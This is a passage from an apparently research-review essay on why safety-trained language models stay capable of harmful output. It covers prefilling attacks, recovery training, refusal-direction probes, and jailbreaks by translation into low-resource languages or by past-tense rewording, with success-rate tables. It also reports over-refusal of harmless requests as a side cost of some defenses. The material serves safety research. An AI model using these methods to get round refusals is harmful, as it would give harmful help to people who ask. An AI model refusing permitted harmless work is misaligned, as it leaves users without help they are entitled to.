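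These scores show that a forced opening need not damage a model's general abilities. But neither test covers anything the model learned to refuse, so the scores can't be used to judge whether safety training had damaged its knowledge of, say, nerve agents.

Struppek and colleagues compared harmful answers from three prefilled models with answers from versions of those models whose weights other people had edited to remove refusals. For each request, they took the most helpful answer from each version and had GPT-5.2 choose the clearer and more complete one. GPT-5.2 chose the prefilled model's answer in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but the edited model's answer in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

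The selection favored prefilling because it drew on up to 115 prefilled responses per request, compared with five from the edited model. Even with this advantage, the Qwen3-Next models could evidently write better harmful answers than prefilling produced. A mediocre answer after a prefill is therefore poor evidence that safety training destroyed the ability to write a good one.

### Models that never learned to refuse

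To measure how much suppression is left after the opening, researchers need to compare the attack's success rate with that of a model without safety training, using the same requests, openings and judge. A 90% success rate could mean that safety training has no effect after the opening, or that it prevents one harmful answer in ten. Even a 30% rate could mean no effect, if the model without safety training does no better.

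In December 2024, Xue and colleagues tested prefilling on Vicuna-13B, a safety-trained chat model, and on an "uncensored" counterpart. They fixed different numbers of tokens at the start of the response and found that safety training did not help against the attack. With six tokens fixed, the attack succeeded on about 90% of harmful instructions given to the safety-trained Vicuna.

The paper's model list gives WizardLM-13B-Uncensored as the model without safety training, though, so it may differ from Vicuna in other ways too. Vicuna was also unusually easy to attack. The same openings succeeded on only about 20% of instructions with Llama-2-13B-Chat, so it is hard to conclude from Vicuna that safety training in general does nothing after the opening.

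The measurements of Struppek and colleagues include closer pairs, in which the base and trained models belong to the same family and have the same size. These are the best-strategy rates on ClearHarm, with the Qwen3 chat model's reasoning switched off:

| Model | No prefill | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 33.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 14B, trained | 3.9% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, base | 53.6% | 89.9% |
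| Llama 3.1 405B, trained | 23.5% | 91.1% |

Without prefilling, the trained models were about 30 points less harmful than their base models, but prefilling eliminated the difference. On a second set of 313 requests covering a wider range of harms, prefilling shrank the gap for Llama from 51 points to 5. These comparisons are much better evidence than the high rates themselves for claim (b), that suppression holds only on the training distribution, because they show that the measurable effect of safety training was largely limited to the opening of the response.

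Some suppression may still have gone undetected. The rates with prefilling are all close to the ceiling, where differences are hard to see. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, which should make them more helpful with harmful requests and could offset a small remaining tendency to refuse. A helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, would be a better control than a base model.

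When Struppek and colleagues fixed the start of the trained Qwen3 14B's reasoning, the best strategy reached 55.3%, compared with 89.4% for the base model. Either judge alone would have put the trained model's figure above 90%, so the gap may reflect real suppression or disagreement about how to score a harmful chain of thought that ends in a refusal.

### The pull toward consistency

The base models in the table pose a problem for the gating interpretation. Nobody had trained them to refuse, yet prefilling raised the attack success rate on Qwen3 14B from 33.5% to 89.4%. Getting past a learned refusal can't explain that increase, so the opening must also work by indicating what kind of text comes next.

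A text predictor has good reason to use that information. In ordinary writing, an author who has started to give instructions usually goes on to give them. Suppose that, before any response exists, a safety-trained model gives compliance a probability of only 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a certain opening occurs in 30% of compliant responses and in 1 in 100,000 refusals, which makes it 30,000 times more common in compliant ones. Bayes' rule gives

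odds of compliance after the opening = (1 / 999) × 30,000 ≈ 30

or a probability of about 97%. A very strong tendency to refuse the request would thus give way to a few words of contrary evidence. On this view, prefilling shows a pull toward consistency at least as much as it shows a weak gate. It would be a case of competing objectives, where the habit of continuing text plausibly outweighs the refusal, and it need not mean that safety training failed to generalize.

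Qi and colleagues' experiment with refusal openings also supports this view. Their base models mostly continued a prefilled refusal as a refusal, even though they had no safety training. The differences between strategies support it too. Every opening displaced the usual first words of a refusal, but the average success rate across the six large models was 73.7% for the best strategy and 19.6% for one of the weakest. If only the position of the refusal mattered, the content of the opening should have made much less difference.

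But consistency can't be the whole explanation. Several reasoning models wrote harmful instructions in their chain of thought and then refused at the start of the final answer, where safety training usually teaches models to refuse. Xue and colleagues also reduced the success rate on Vicuna-13B from 90.4% to 6.9% just by including in the prompt examples of answers that start to comply and then change course. The same method made models refuse harmless requests more often, so they may have been copying the pattern more than recognizing harm. Still, the result shows that a compliant opening doesn't force a model to continue.

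Both explanations imply that the model still has the capability. An opening of a sentence or so doesn't contain the instructions that follow it, so the model has to produce them from what is already in its weights. If safety training had removed the ability, the model's tendency to stay consistent with the opening would produce a confident continuation with nothing useful in it. Both explanations also rule out a universal gate in these models, because such a gate would have made them stop and refuse.

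There is disagreement about why safety training stops suppressing a capability when the user writes the opening of the response. If the cause is that safety training rarely includes responses that have begun to comply, adding examples that begin to comply and then refuse should extend refusals to these cases. If the main cause is a habit of continuing text consistently with its opening, which pretraining has reinforced across an enormous amount of text, the same examples would have to overcome that habit, and the model might refuse only after openings similar to those in training.

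## Training models to refuse partway through a response

Qi and colleagues tested whether examples of changing course could repair Llama-2-7B-Chat. They collected 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal from the model itself and a harmful answer from a version they had jailbroken by fine-tuning. A *recovery example* consists of the instruction, the first k tokens of the harmful answer and then, often in mid-sentence, the refusal. In half of the cases k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. Training raised

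ln p( refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer )

The model learned to predict only the refusal, with the harmful tokens serving as context. To keep it useful, Qi and colleagues mixed in harmless instructions with the original model's own answers. These are the shares of harmful responses under several attacks, including retraining:

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
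|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated suffix search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Retraining on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Retraining on examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Retraining on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |

The test openings came from a different model than the training openings and answered different instructions, so Llama had learned more than how to react to particular texts. The training did not include suffixes or unusual sampling settings, but these tend to produce compliant openings, and a model that can refuse partway through a response can still refuse after one. The training made the model slightly less useful, with its win rate against a reference model on harmless instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

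In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the success rate of 10-token prefills fell from 81.5% to 0.6%.

### A wider gate or a lost capability

A low success rate after prefilling could mean that the model now refuses at more positions, or that it can no longer write the harmful answer. Recovery training can succeed completely without the second. Suppose that at each token of a harmful answer, the trained model breaks off to refuse with probability s, and otherwise picks the next word just as it did before:

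p_new(v) = (1 − s) · p_old(v), for every token v that continues the answer

With s = 5%, the chance of generating 60 tokens without refusing is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. This is close to the prefilling results in the table, even though such a gate doesn't change the model's knowledge of how to continue the answer. The gate would also explain why divergence at later tokens is higher after recovery training.

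Retraining is more informative. The obedience examples teach the model to describe itself as fully obedient and to open its answers agreeably, not how to do anything harmful, yet they brought the recovery-trained model to 53.9%. In another test, Qi and colleagues retrained that model on 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, with a trigger phrase in the requests that received harmful answers. It then gave harmful responses to 80.0% of test requests that contained the phrase and 3.9% of those that didn't. The same weights produced both results, so the model still had the ability to give harmful answers when it refused requests without the phrase.

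Recovery training made retraining on harmful examples less effective, with a final rate of 55.2% instead of 88.9%. This could reflect some loss of ability, but a simpler explanation is that retraining had to undo refusals at many positions instead of a few. A comparison with a model that never had the knowledge could distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

### Openings longer than those in training

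The recovery examples contained at most 100 harmful tokens. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tried much longer openings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, used the beginnings of these answers as prefills, and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal.

After 500 harmful tokens, the original Gemma-2-9B chat model refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests. A version with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time. It still refused after harmful passages much longer than those used in training, but less reliably. Claim (b), that suppression holds only on the training distribution, is too strict if it means that suppression ends abruptly outside that distribution.

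Results on other attacks were mixed. AutoDAN, an automated search for fluent jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 94% of requests with the recovery-trained Gemma and 92% with the original. Fang and colleagues found that recovery training cut AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 17% to 3%. The two studies used different models and scoring, so it is unclear how much recovery training usually helps against such attacks.

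The later refusals were also fragile. Zhang and colleagues retrained the recovery-trained Gemma for 50 steps on ordinary instructions, and its refusal rate after a 100-token harmful opening dropped from 90% to 10%. Harmless retraining did little damage in Qi and colleagues' table, but those test requests had no prefilled opening. Refusals at the start of a response may survive retraining that removes most later ones, though the two studies also used different models. Harmless instructions are unlikely to have taught Gemma much about committing crimes, so the drop is consistent with retraining having weakened a gate on what the model could already do. However, Zhang and colleagues counted refusals and did not grade the quality of what the model wrote instead.

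### Recognizing harm at the start of a turn

Any-Depth Alignment can make a model refuse partway through a response without retraining it. A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the method makes a temporary copy of the text so far and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the response ends there. Otherwise, the method discards the copy and the original response continues.

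With this procedure, Gemma-2-9B refused 79% to 94% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. Without it, the model almost never refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening, but more than 95% with the added marker, even after 500 tokens. The method rarely stopped Gemma on harmless requests. It did so on at most 0.6% of items in seven sets of harmless tasks, and on 6.2% of items in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

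Because the weights stay the same, the capability must be just as intact when the model refuses as when it complies. The marker returns the model to a position where safety training taught it to refuse, which is good evidence that its refusals depend on that position. The model also has more information than it did at the start, because its context now includes the harmful text.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same information in the activations by training a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless conversations at an inserted marker. The probe was more than 99.5% accurate on conversations held out from training. As a safeguard, it stopped nearly all prefilled responses, even after 2,500 tokens, including in a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when given the marker. Probes on the last ordinary word of the response did worse. After Gemma-2 was retrained on harmful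 answers, the probe still caught about 90% of the harmful responses.

So these models had information that their text was harmful while they continued to write it. Safety-relevant information can evidently go unused in a network, just as a harmful capability can. The probe alone would be weak evidence of this, because a classifier trained on 600,000 labeled examples may pick up information that plays no part in the model's refusals. The experiment with generated refusals is stronger evidence because the model uses the information to refuse. Neither result shows that safety training created this information, since a base model might also distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

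### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Recovery examples put the harmful text at the start of the response. Lyu and colleagues instead had the model begin with a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point and let the model continue. Models with ordinary refusal training usually continued the harmful answer, even when the refusal before it was many tokens long.

They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat against this attack. For each request, they tried a 50-token harmful passage at 32 random positions in a refusal and calculated

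Φ = H − R

at each one. H is the average log-probability per token of the harmful continuation, and R is that of the likeliest of four stock refusals. The position with the highest Φ is the one where the model is most inclined to continue harmfully, and training taught it to return to the refusal from there. For comparison, Lyu and colleagues trained one model on ordinary refusals and another on recovery examples with 50-token harmful openings. The attack success rates were:

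| Training | Inserted, 25 tokens | Inserted, 100 tokens | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Harmful passages anywhere | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is the model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun, rather than the depth of safety training (the number of tokens over which the training takes effect). They argue that training should therefore teach the model to abandon a harmful passage wherever one occurs.

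The table supports this only in part. Training on harmful openings left a gap in the middle of refusals, but it still cut the success rate of 25-token insertions from 76.6% to 18.4%, even though the training included no insertions. Training on inserted passages offered no extra protection at the start of a response, where there is no earlier refusal for the model to return to. On Gemma-2-9B, 25-token harmful openings succeeded 13.8% of the time after this training, compared with 7.1% after training on openings. Each kind of training worked best on partial responses like its own examples and carried over incompletely to the other kind, as one would expect of a gate without a sharp boundary.

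The model trained on inserted passages also resisted attacks that were not used in its training. The success rate of suffix search fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, and three other automated attacks succeeded on 1% of requests or fewer. The baseline was the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, so some of the improvement may come from additional safety training in general rather than from the inserted passages. Testing whether the model had lost capabilities would require retraining it on harmful data, which the main experiments do not include.

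### Stronger suppression from staged training

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026) deepened refusals without constructing half-harmful responses. It used DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to train three models that others had already edited to remove refusals. The method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs by difficulty. A pair is easy if the model's answer before this training resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. Training goes through three stages of increasing difficulty and introduces harder pairs gradually within each stage.

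DPO measures progress relative to a fixed reference model, and its training signal weakens as the trained model moves away from that reference in the desired direction. Staged-Competence makes the latest model the new reference after each stage, which restores the signal. This probably helps explain why its effect reaches so far into the response. Between tokens 20 and 100, it lowers the log-probability of unsafe tokens by an average of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. A drop of 9.0 makes a typical unsafe token about 8,000 times less likely.

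That drop could occur without erasure. In the equation above, a model that retained the whole answer but broke off with a probability of 99.99% at each token would produce a drop of about the same size. The prefilling results are also evidence against erasure. With harmful openings, the three models still gave harmful responses 15% to 29% of the time, down from 34% to 60% with standard DPO. The suppression was measured on particular unsafe texts, and the models could evidently still produce others.

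The refusals extended to subjects that had little coverage in training. For categories of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training requests, the rate of harmful responses was 7.5%, compared with 29.7% for standard DPO. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up only 2.1% of the training requests, the rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. Averaged over five jailbreaks, attack success fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest stayed near zero, and scores on two general benchmarks changed by about three points at most. The study did not retrain the finished models on harmful data, so it shows that they refuse in more cases but can't rule out that they also lost some harmful capabilities.

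### Deciding before answering

The model in *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) writes down a decision before it replies, and its training most affects the tokens around that decision. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if it writes the correct decision in the last turn and then a reply. The correct decision is "refuse" for conversations known to be harmful and "comply" for those known to be harmless.

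Because the decision is written out, researchers can overwrite it and see how the reply changes. Forcing a refusal decision made every reply safe, even before training. After training, changing the decision could still make replies safer or less safe, which would be hard to explain if the model had lost the ability to help. Training also made replies somewhat safer even when the decision was the same, so the decision was not the only safeguard.

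The tests included multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, a type of attack absent from training. On these attacks, the share of safe responses rose from 38.0% to 58.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22.3% to 75.2% for Qwen3-8B. But both models also refused more harmless requests, with refusals on XSTest rising from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

Training on harmless requests can reduce this over-refusal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SAVeR²* that their safety training raised a reasoning model's average refusal rate on three sets of harmless requests from 4.7% to 47.7%. When they also rewarded the model for recognizing and answering harmless requests, the rate was 22.3%, but its safety score on harmful requests was 96.1% instead of 99.0%.

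## Requests in low-resource languages

Translating a request is one of the simplest ways to take it outside the range of safety training without changing what it asks for. In October 2023, Yong and colleagues ran 520 harmful English instructions through Google Translate into twelve languages and gave them to GPT-4. They translated the responses back into English and labeled each one by hand. A response was unclear if it was nonsense, or if it neither refused nor offered anything harmful. These are the results for English and seven of the other languages:

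| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, counts a request as answered if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the last four rows). It describes an attacker who can try all four translations and keep the best result. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, the four rates would combine to

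1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) ≈ 84%

so extra attempts are enough to explain the rise from Zulu's 53% to 79%. The same best-of-four rule gave 22% for a group of mid-resource languages and 11% for a high-resource group. The comparison between groups is therefore fair, even though 79% overstates what a single translation achieves.

GPT-4 rarely refused requests in Hmong or Guarani, so the low success rates in those languages don't mean it was safer in them. About two-thirds of its responses were unclear. Among the unclear responses in low-resource languages, some repeated phrases, some translated the request into English, and some explained a sensitive term without giving instructions. In one case, GPT-4 took "script" in a request for a hacking script to mean a stage play. Yong and colleagues did not determine how much of this came from bad machine translation and how much from GPT-4's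 weak command of the languages. They also noticed that the successful answers were less detailed than those from a role-play jailbreak in English.

Other models behaved similarly to GPT-4. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models and found a higher share of unsafe responses in every non-English language tested than in English.

### Not recognizing harm, or not acting on it

Yong and colleagues see their result as a case of mismatched generalization, in which the model is capable in a language that safety training did not cover. GPT-4 may instead have understood a Zulu request well enough to answer it but not well enough to recognize it as harmful. The weakness would then be in the model's comprehension, which comes mostly from pretraining, and more safety training in English would do little to fix it.

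*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and reports that most attribute the poor transfer of safety training to uneven multilingual representations. A representation is the way a network's activations encode something, in this case the harmfulness of a request. If pretraining included little Zulu, the network may encode the harmfulness of a Zulu request weakly or unclearly.

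A model that misses the harm and a model that detects it but doesn't react both give an answer, so a response can't show which explanation is right. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, therefore examined the activations of three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used machine translations of 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in 23 languages. They classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl (a large public collection of web pages), low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%, and medium-resource otherwise.

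On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Qwen's rate fell furthest, from 85.6% in high-resource languages to 28.8% in low-resource ones, while Gemma's fell from 94.5% to 70.3%. The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they still mostly treated the two kinds of request differently. But Qwen refused both kinds at similar rates in Amharic (4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones) and Yoruba (43.5% and 39.8%).

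The automated judge was told to count garbled or irrelevant responses as non-refusals unless they clearly declined. The non-refusals therefore include an unknown number of useless responses of the kind that Yong and colleagues labeled unclear. These rates are good evidence of where refusals fail, but not of how often the models gave competent help.

### Harmfulness scores that fall below the threshold

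To measure whether a model registers harm, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction v from requests in the ten high-resource languages, using the same difference of averages as Arditi and colleagues and rescaling it to length one. Each request x then gets a score

s(x) = h(x) · v

where h(x) is the activation at the last token of the request, in a chosen middle layer. A higher score means that the request lies further toward the harmful side. Refusals clearly depend on this direction. When Aziz and colleagues removed it, refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

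They then scored requests in languages they had not used to construct the direction. They measured separation as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50% if the scores carry no information. This probability was above 85% for most languages and well above 50% for all of them. It was high in several cases where the model seldom refused.

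However, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores overall. A toy example shows how a model can separate the two kinds of request and still fail to refuse. Suppose that it refuses whenever the score is 6 or more, and that there are three requests of each kind:

| Case | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource language | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9, 10 | 3 of 3 |
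| Low-resource language, scores shifted down | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 7 | 1 of 3 |
| The same language after adding 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 7, 8, 10 | 3 of 3 |
| Low-resource language, scores mixed | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 0 of 3 |

In the second row, every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one, but two harmful requests fall below the threshold. Adding 3 to every score makes the model refuse all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. In the last row, no number added to every score would do this. Adding 3 would make the model refuse two harmful requests and one harmless one.

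Real models often resembled the shifted case. When Aziz and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the activations, the models refused more harmful requests in low-resource languages, but reaching the peak refusal rate required adding more of the direction than in high-resource languages.

Adding a refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so the restored refusals don't prove that the models had already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues tested a more informative, selective intervention. They trained a small classifier on the activations and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. They then added the direction only for requests that the classifier marked as harmful and removed it for the rest. Refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals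 of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. The weights did not change, so the network already contained the information that the classifier used.

The classifier may still have detected differences in subject rather than harm, because the harmful requests came from safety test sets and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. A model could distinguish a question about explosives from one about recipes without representing the first as dangerous. Bad translation is less of a concern, because the method also worked on harmful requests that native speakers of Indonesian and related regional languages had written or edited. On these requests, Gemma's refusal rate rose from 14.9% to 88.7%, and Llama's from 16.2% to 60.4%.

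### Languages in which the signal is weak

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had made similar measurements in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* but reached a different conclusion. They found roughly the same refusal direction in all 14 languages they compared, but harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct clusters outside English. They called this insufficient separation a key factor in jailbreaks that use translation.

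Their measure was the silhouette score, which compares a request's average distance a to others of its own kind with its average distance b to the opposite kind:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, it does not predict the languages in which the model complies with harmful requests. English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that harmful Yoruba requests form a compact cluster that is poorly separated from the harmless one.

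Results from Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, fit the weak-separation account better. Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B on languages that the earlier studies had not covered:

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance with harmful requests | Compliance after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
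| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

For comparison, English had a silhouette score of 0.356 and a compliance rate of 4.9%. The English direction restored nearly all refusals in Belarusian, as the threshold account predicts, but it left more than 40% of harmful requests in Tajik and Bashkir without a refusal. Directions that Ivanova derived from Tajik or Bashkir requests did not reliably control refusals in any language, including their own.

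A model may still represent the harm when silhouette scores are low, because the score depends on distances across all the dimensions of the activations, most of which have nothing to do with harm. Suppose two requests of the same kind are typically 10 units apart, and harmful requests are shifted by 3 units along one direction. The average distance between the two kinds is about √(10² + 3²) = 10.44, so the silhouette score is only 0.44 / 10.44 = 0.04, about the same as for Bashkir. If requests of the same kind vary by much less than 3 units along that direction, it still separates the two kinds almost perfectly. This may partly explain why researchers who look at whole clusters find weak representations while Aziz and colleagues find usable ones.

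Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one at the layer used for the experiments, but resembled it more closely at later layers. The network may encode harm in Bashkir at a different depth. The study used a single model and relied on machine translations. Ivanova could check these only through related languages, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

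Aziz and colleagues report that their method sometimes failed. In Amharic, their classifier marked 83.6% of harmful requests to Qwen as harmful, and the method added the direction to those requests. Yet more than half of all the harmful requests were marked and still not refused. With Llama, a classifier calibrated only on high-resource languages narrowed the gap between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 26.6 to 19.0 percentage points. Using examples from the target language raised the gap to 41.5 points.

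The remaining failures differed by model. With Gemma, 93.7% of them occurred because the classifier missed the harm. With Qwen, 67.8% occurred after the classifier had detected the harm and the method had added the direction. The summary "action failures, not representation failures" therefore oversimplifies the results. The results show, as the paper concludes, that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the missing refusals. A weaker encoding probably also contributes in languages such as Bashkir and Tajik.

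### How far English safety training reaches

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that DPO training in English to make models less toxic also made them less toxic in languages that the training did not include. This contradicts a strict reading of claim (b), that suppression holds only on the training distribution. The effect was larger for languages that the model represented more like English, as measured by how well it could match sentences with their translations. The tests covered only high- and mid-resource languages, and writing less toxic text is a different task from refusing a request. Still, suppression evidently spreads to other languages to the extent that the model represents them in a similar way.

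The studies of refusals can't isolate the role of safety data as clearly. A language's share of Common Crawl approximates its share of pretraining text, and languages with little web text probably have little safety data too. When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, either shortage could be the cause. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train copies of one base model with and without safety examples in Khmer and compare their refusals.

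### Refusal rates in newer models

Newer closed models mostly refuse plain translated requests. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, gave six models 200 harmful requests in ten languages. Their judge had a separate category for invalid responses, so nonsense did not count as unsafe. These are the shares of unsafe responses in five of the languages:

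| Model | English | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |

The two closed models stayed at or below 8% in all ten languages, while the open ones were much less safe in the weaker languages. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had this problem despite its size.

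GPT-4o's rates of unsafe responses to plain requests were similar across languages, but they diverged when Atil and colleagues added a jailbreak prompt that earlier researchers had optimized against the model. Unsafe responses rose from 4% to 15% in English and from 8% to 82% in Bengali, while in Turkish they fell slightly, from 6% to 5%. Low rates on plain requests therefore do not guarantee that refusals are equally firm in every language.

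Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, also found that translation alone now has little effect. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek gave harmful responses to more than 10% of single requests, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. In 2023, other researchers measured a rate of 83.5% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili on the collection these requests came from. Marx and Dunaiski used only 47 requests with good translations, so DeepSeek's 17.4% is about eight harmful responses, and the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

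Conversations that approached the harmful goal over several turns worked far better, and best in English. The average success rate was 73% in English and, with machine translation, 62% in Swahili, 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa. When native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, the rates in isiZulu and isiXhosa rose by about 12 points each. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to the better translations. But the rate in English rose too, by 15 points, with no translation to correct, so much of the gain may have come from people adapting to the model's replies.

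Developers publish some figures by language. According to *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates differed very little between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. All seven are high- or medium-resource languages by the Common Crawl thresholds, so the figures don't measure how the model responds in Zulu or Amharic.

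Claim (b) therefore fits the smaller open models best, because their refusals weaken sharply in languages that make up little of the web. It also fits GPT-4 in 2023. The rates measured on plain requests give it little support for newer closed models, although outsiders can't tell whether those rates are due to the models or the filters around them.

### Ability in weaker languages

Translated requests give more limited support to claim (a), that the capability is intact. GPT-4's coherent answers in Zulu show that it still had the knowledge needed to answer requests it refused in English. But the answers were less detailed, and most of those in Hmong and Guarani were unusable.

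The optimized jailbreak prompt roughly shows what a model can produce when it mostly stops refusing. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 99% of requests in English and 58% in Telugu, and Llama-3.1-8B to 94.5% in English and 60% in Telugu. On plain requests, both models had been far less safe in Telugu than in English. The reversal suggests that when refusals are mostly removed, the models' ability limits their unsafe output, though they may also have understood the jailbreak prompt less well in Telugu.

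To check whether their intervention harmed the three models, Aziz and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions on general knowledge in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. Scores barely changed, but they had started between 23% and 35%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Either the models know little in these languages or the test brought out little of what they know. In both cases, the scores are weak evidence that the intervention preserved ability. They also give reason to doubt that the models answered competently in many of the cases where refusals were missing.

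Pretraining is a more likely cause of this weakness than safety training. If safety training had destroyed harmful knowledge, the damage should be greatest in English, where most of the safety data is, but jailbroken answers were more detailed in English. This argument isn't conclusive, because the models were strongest in English to begin with, so some loss there could go unnoticed. None of these studies directly tested the explanation by comparing the quality of harmful answers from a safety-trained model and a helpful-only version in the same language.

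## Past-tense requests and agent tasks

A model that answers a harmful request in Zulu may not have understood it well enough to see the harm. Two other tests of claim (b), that suppression holds only on the training distribution, avoid this problem by using plain English. One rephrases harmful requests as questions about the past, and the other gives harmful tasks to a model that can use software tools. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) state a strong form of the claim in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They say that safety training only makes existing patterns of refusal more likely, and is unlikely to generalize to attacks outside the training distribution.

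### Questions about the past

In July 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. Each request got 20 tries with varying wording, and one harmful answer was enough for a success. They then repeated the experiment in the future tense. These are the success rates with GPT-4 as the judge:

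| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

The 20 tries explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense version worked on GPT-4o for 57% of requests. The measured success rate also depended on the judge. With Llama-3 70B judging, the past-tense rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude.

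Andriushchenko and Flammarion think past-tense requests succeed mainly because refusal training contained few past-tense examples. But they could not inspect the closed models' training data, and changing a request's tense also changes its meaning. A question about how people once did something can be ordinary history, which developers want models to answer. The models may have classified the subject as dangerous but the question as acceptable.

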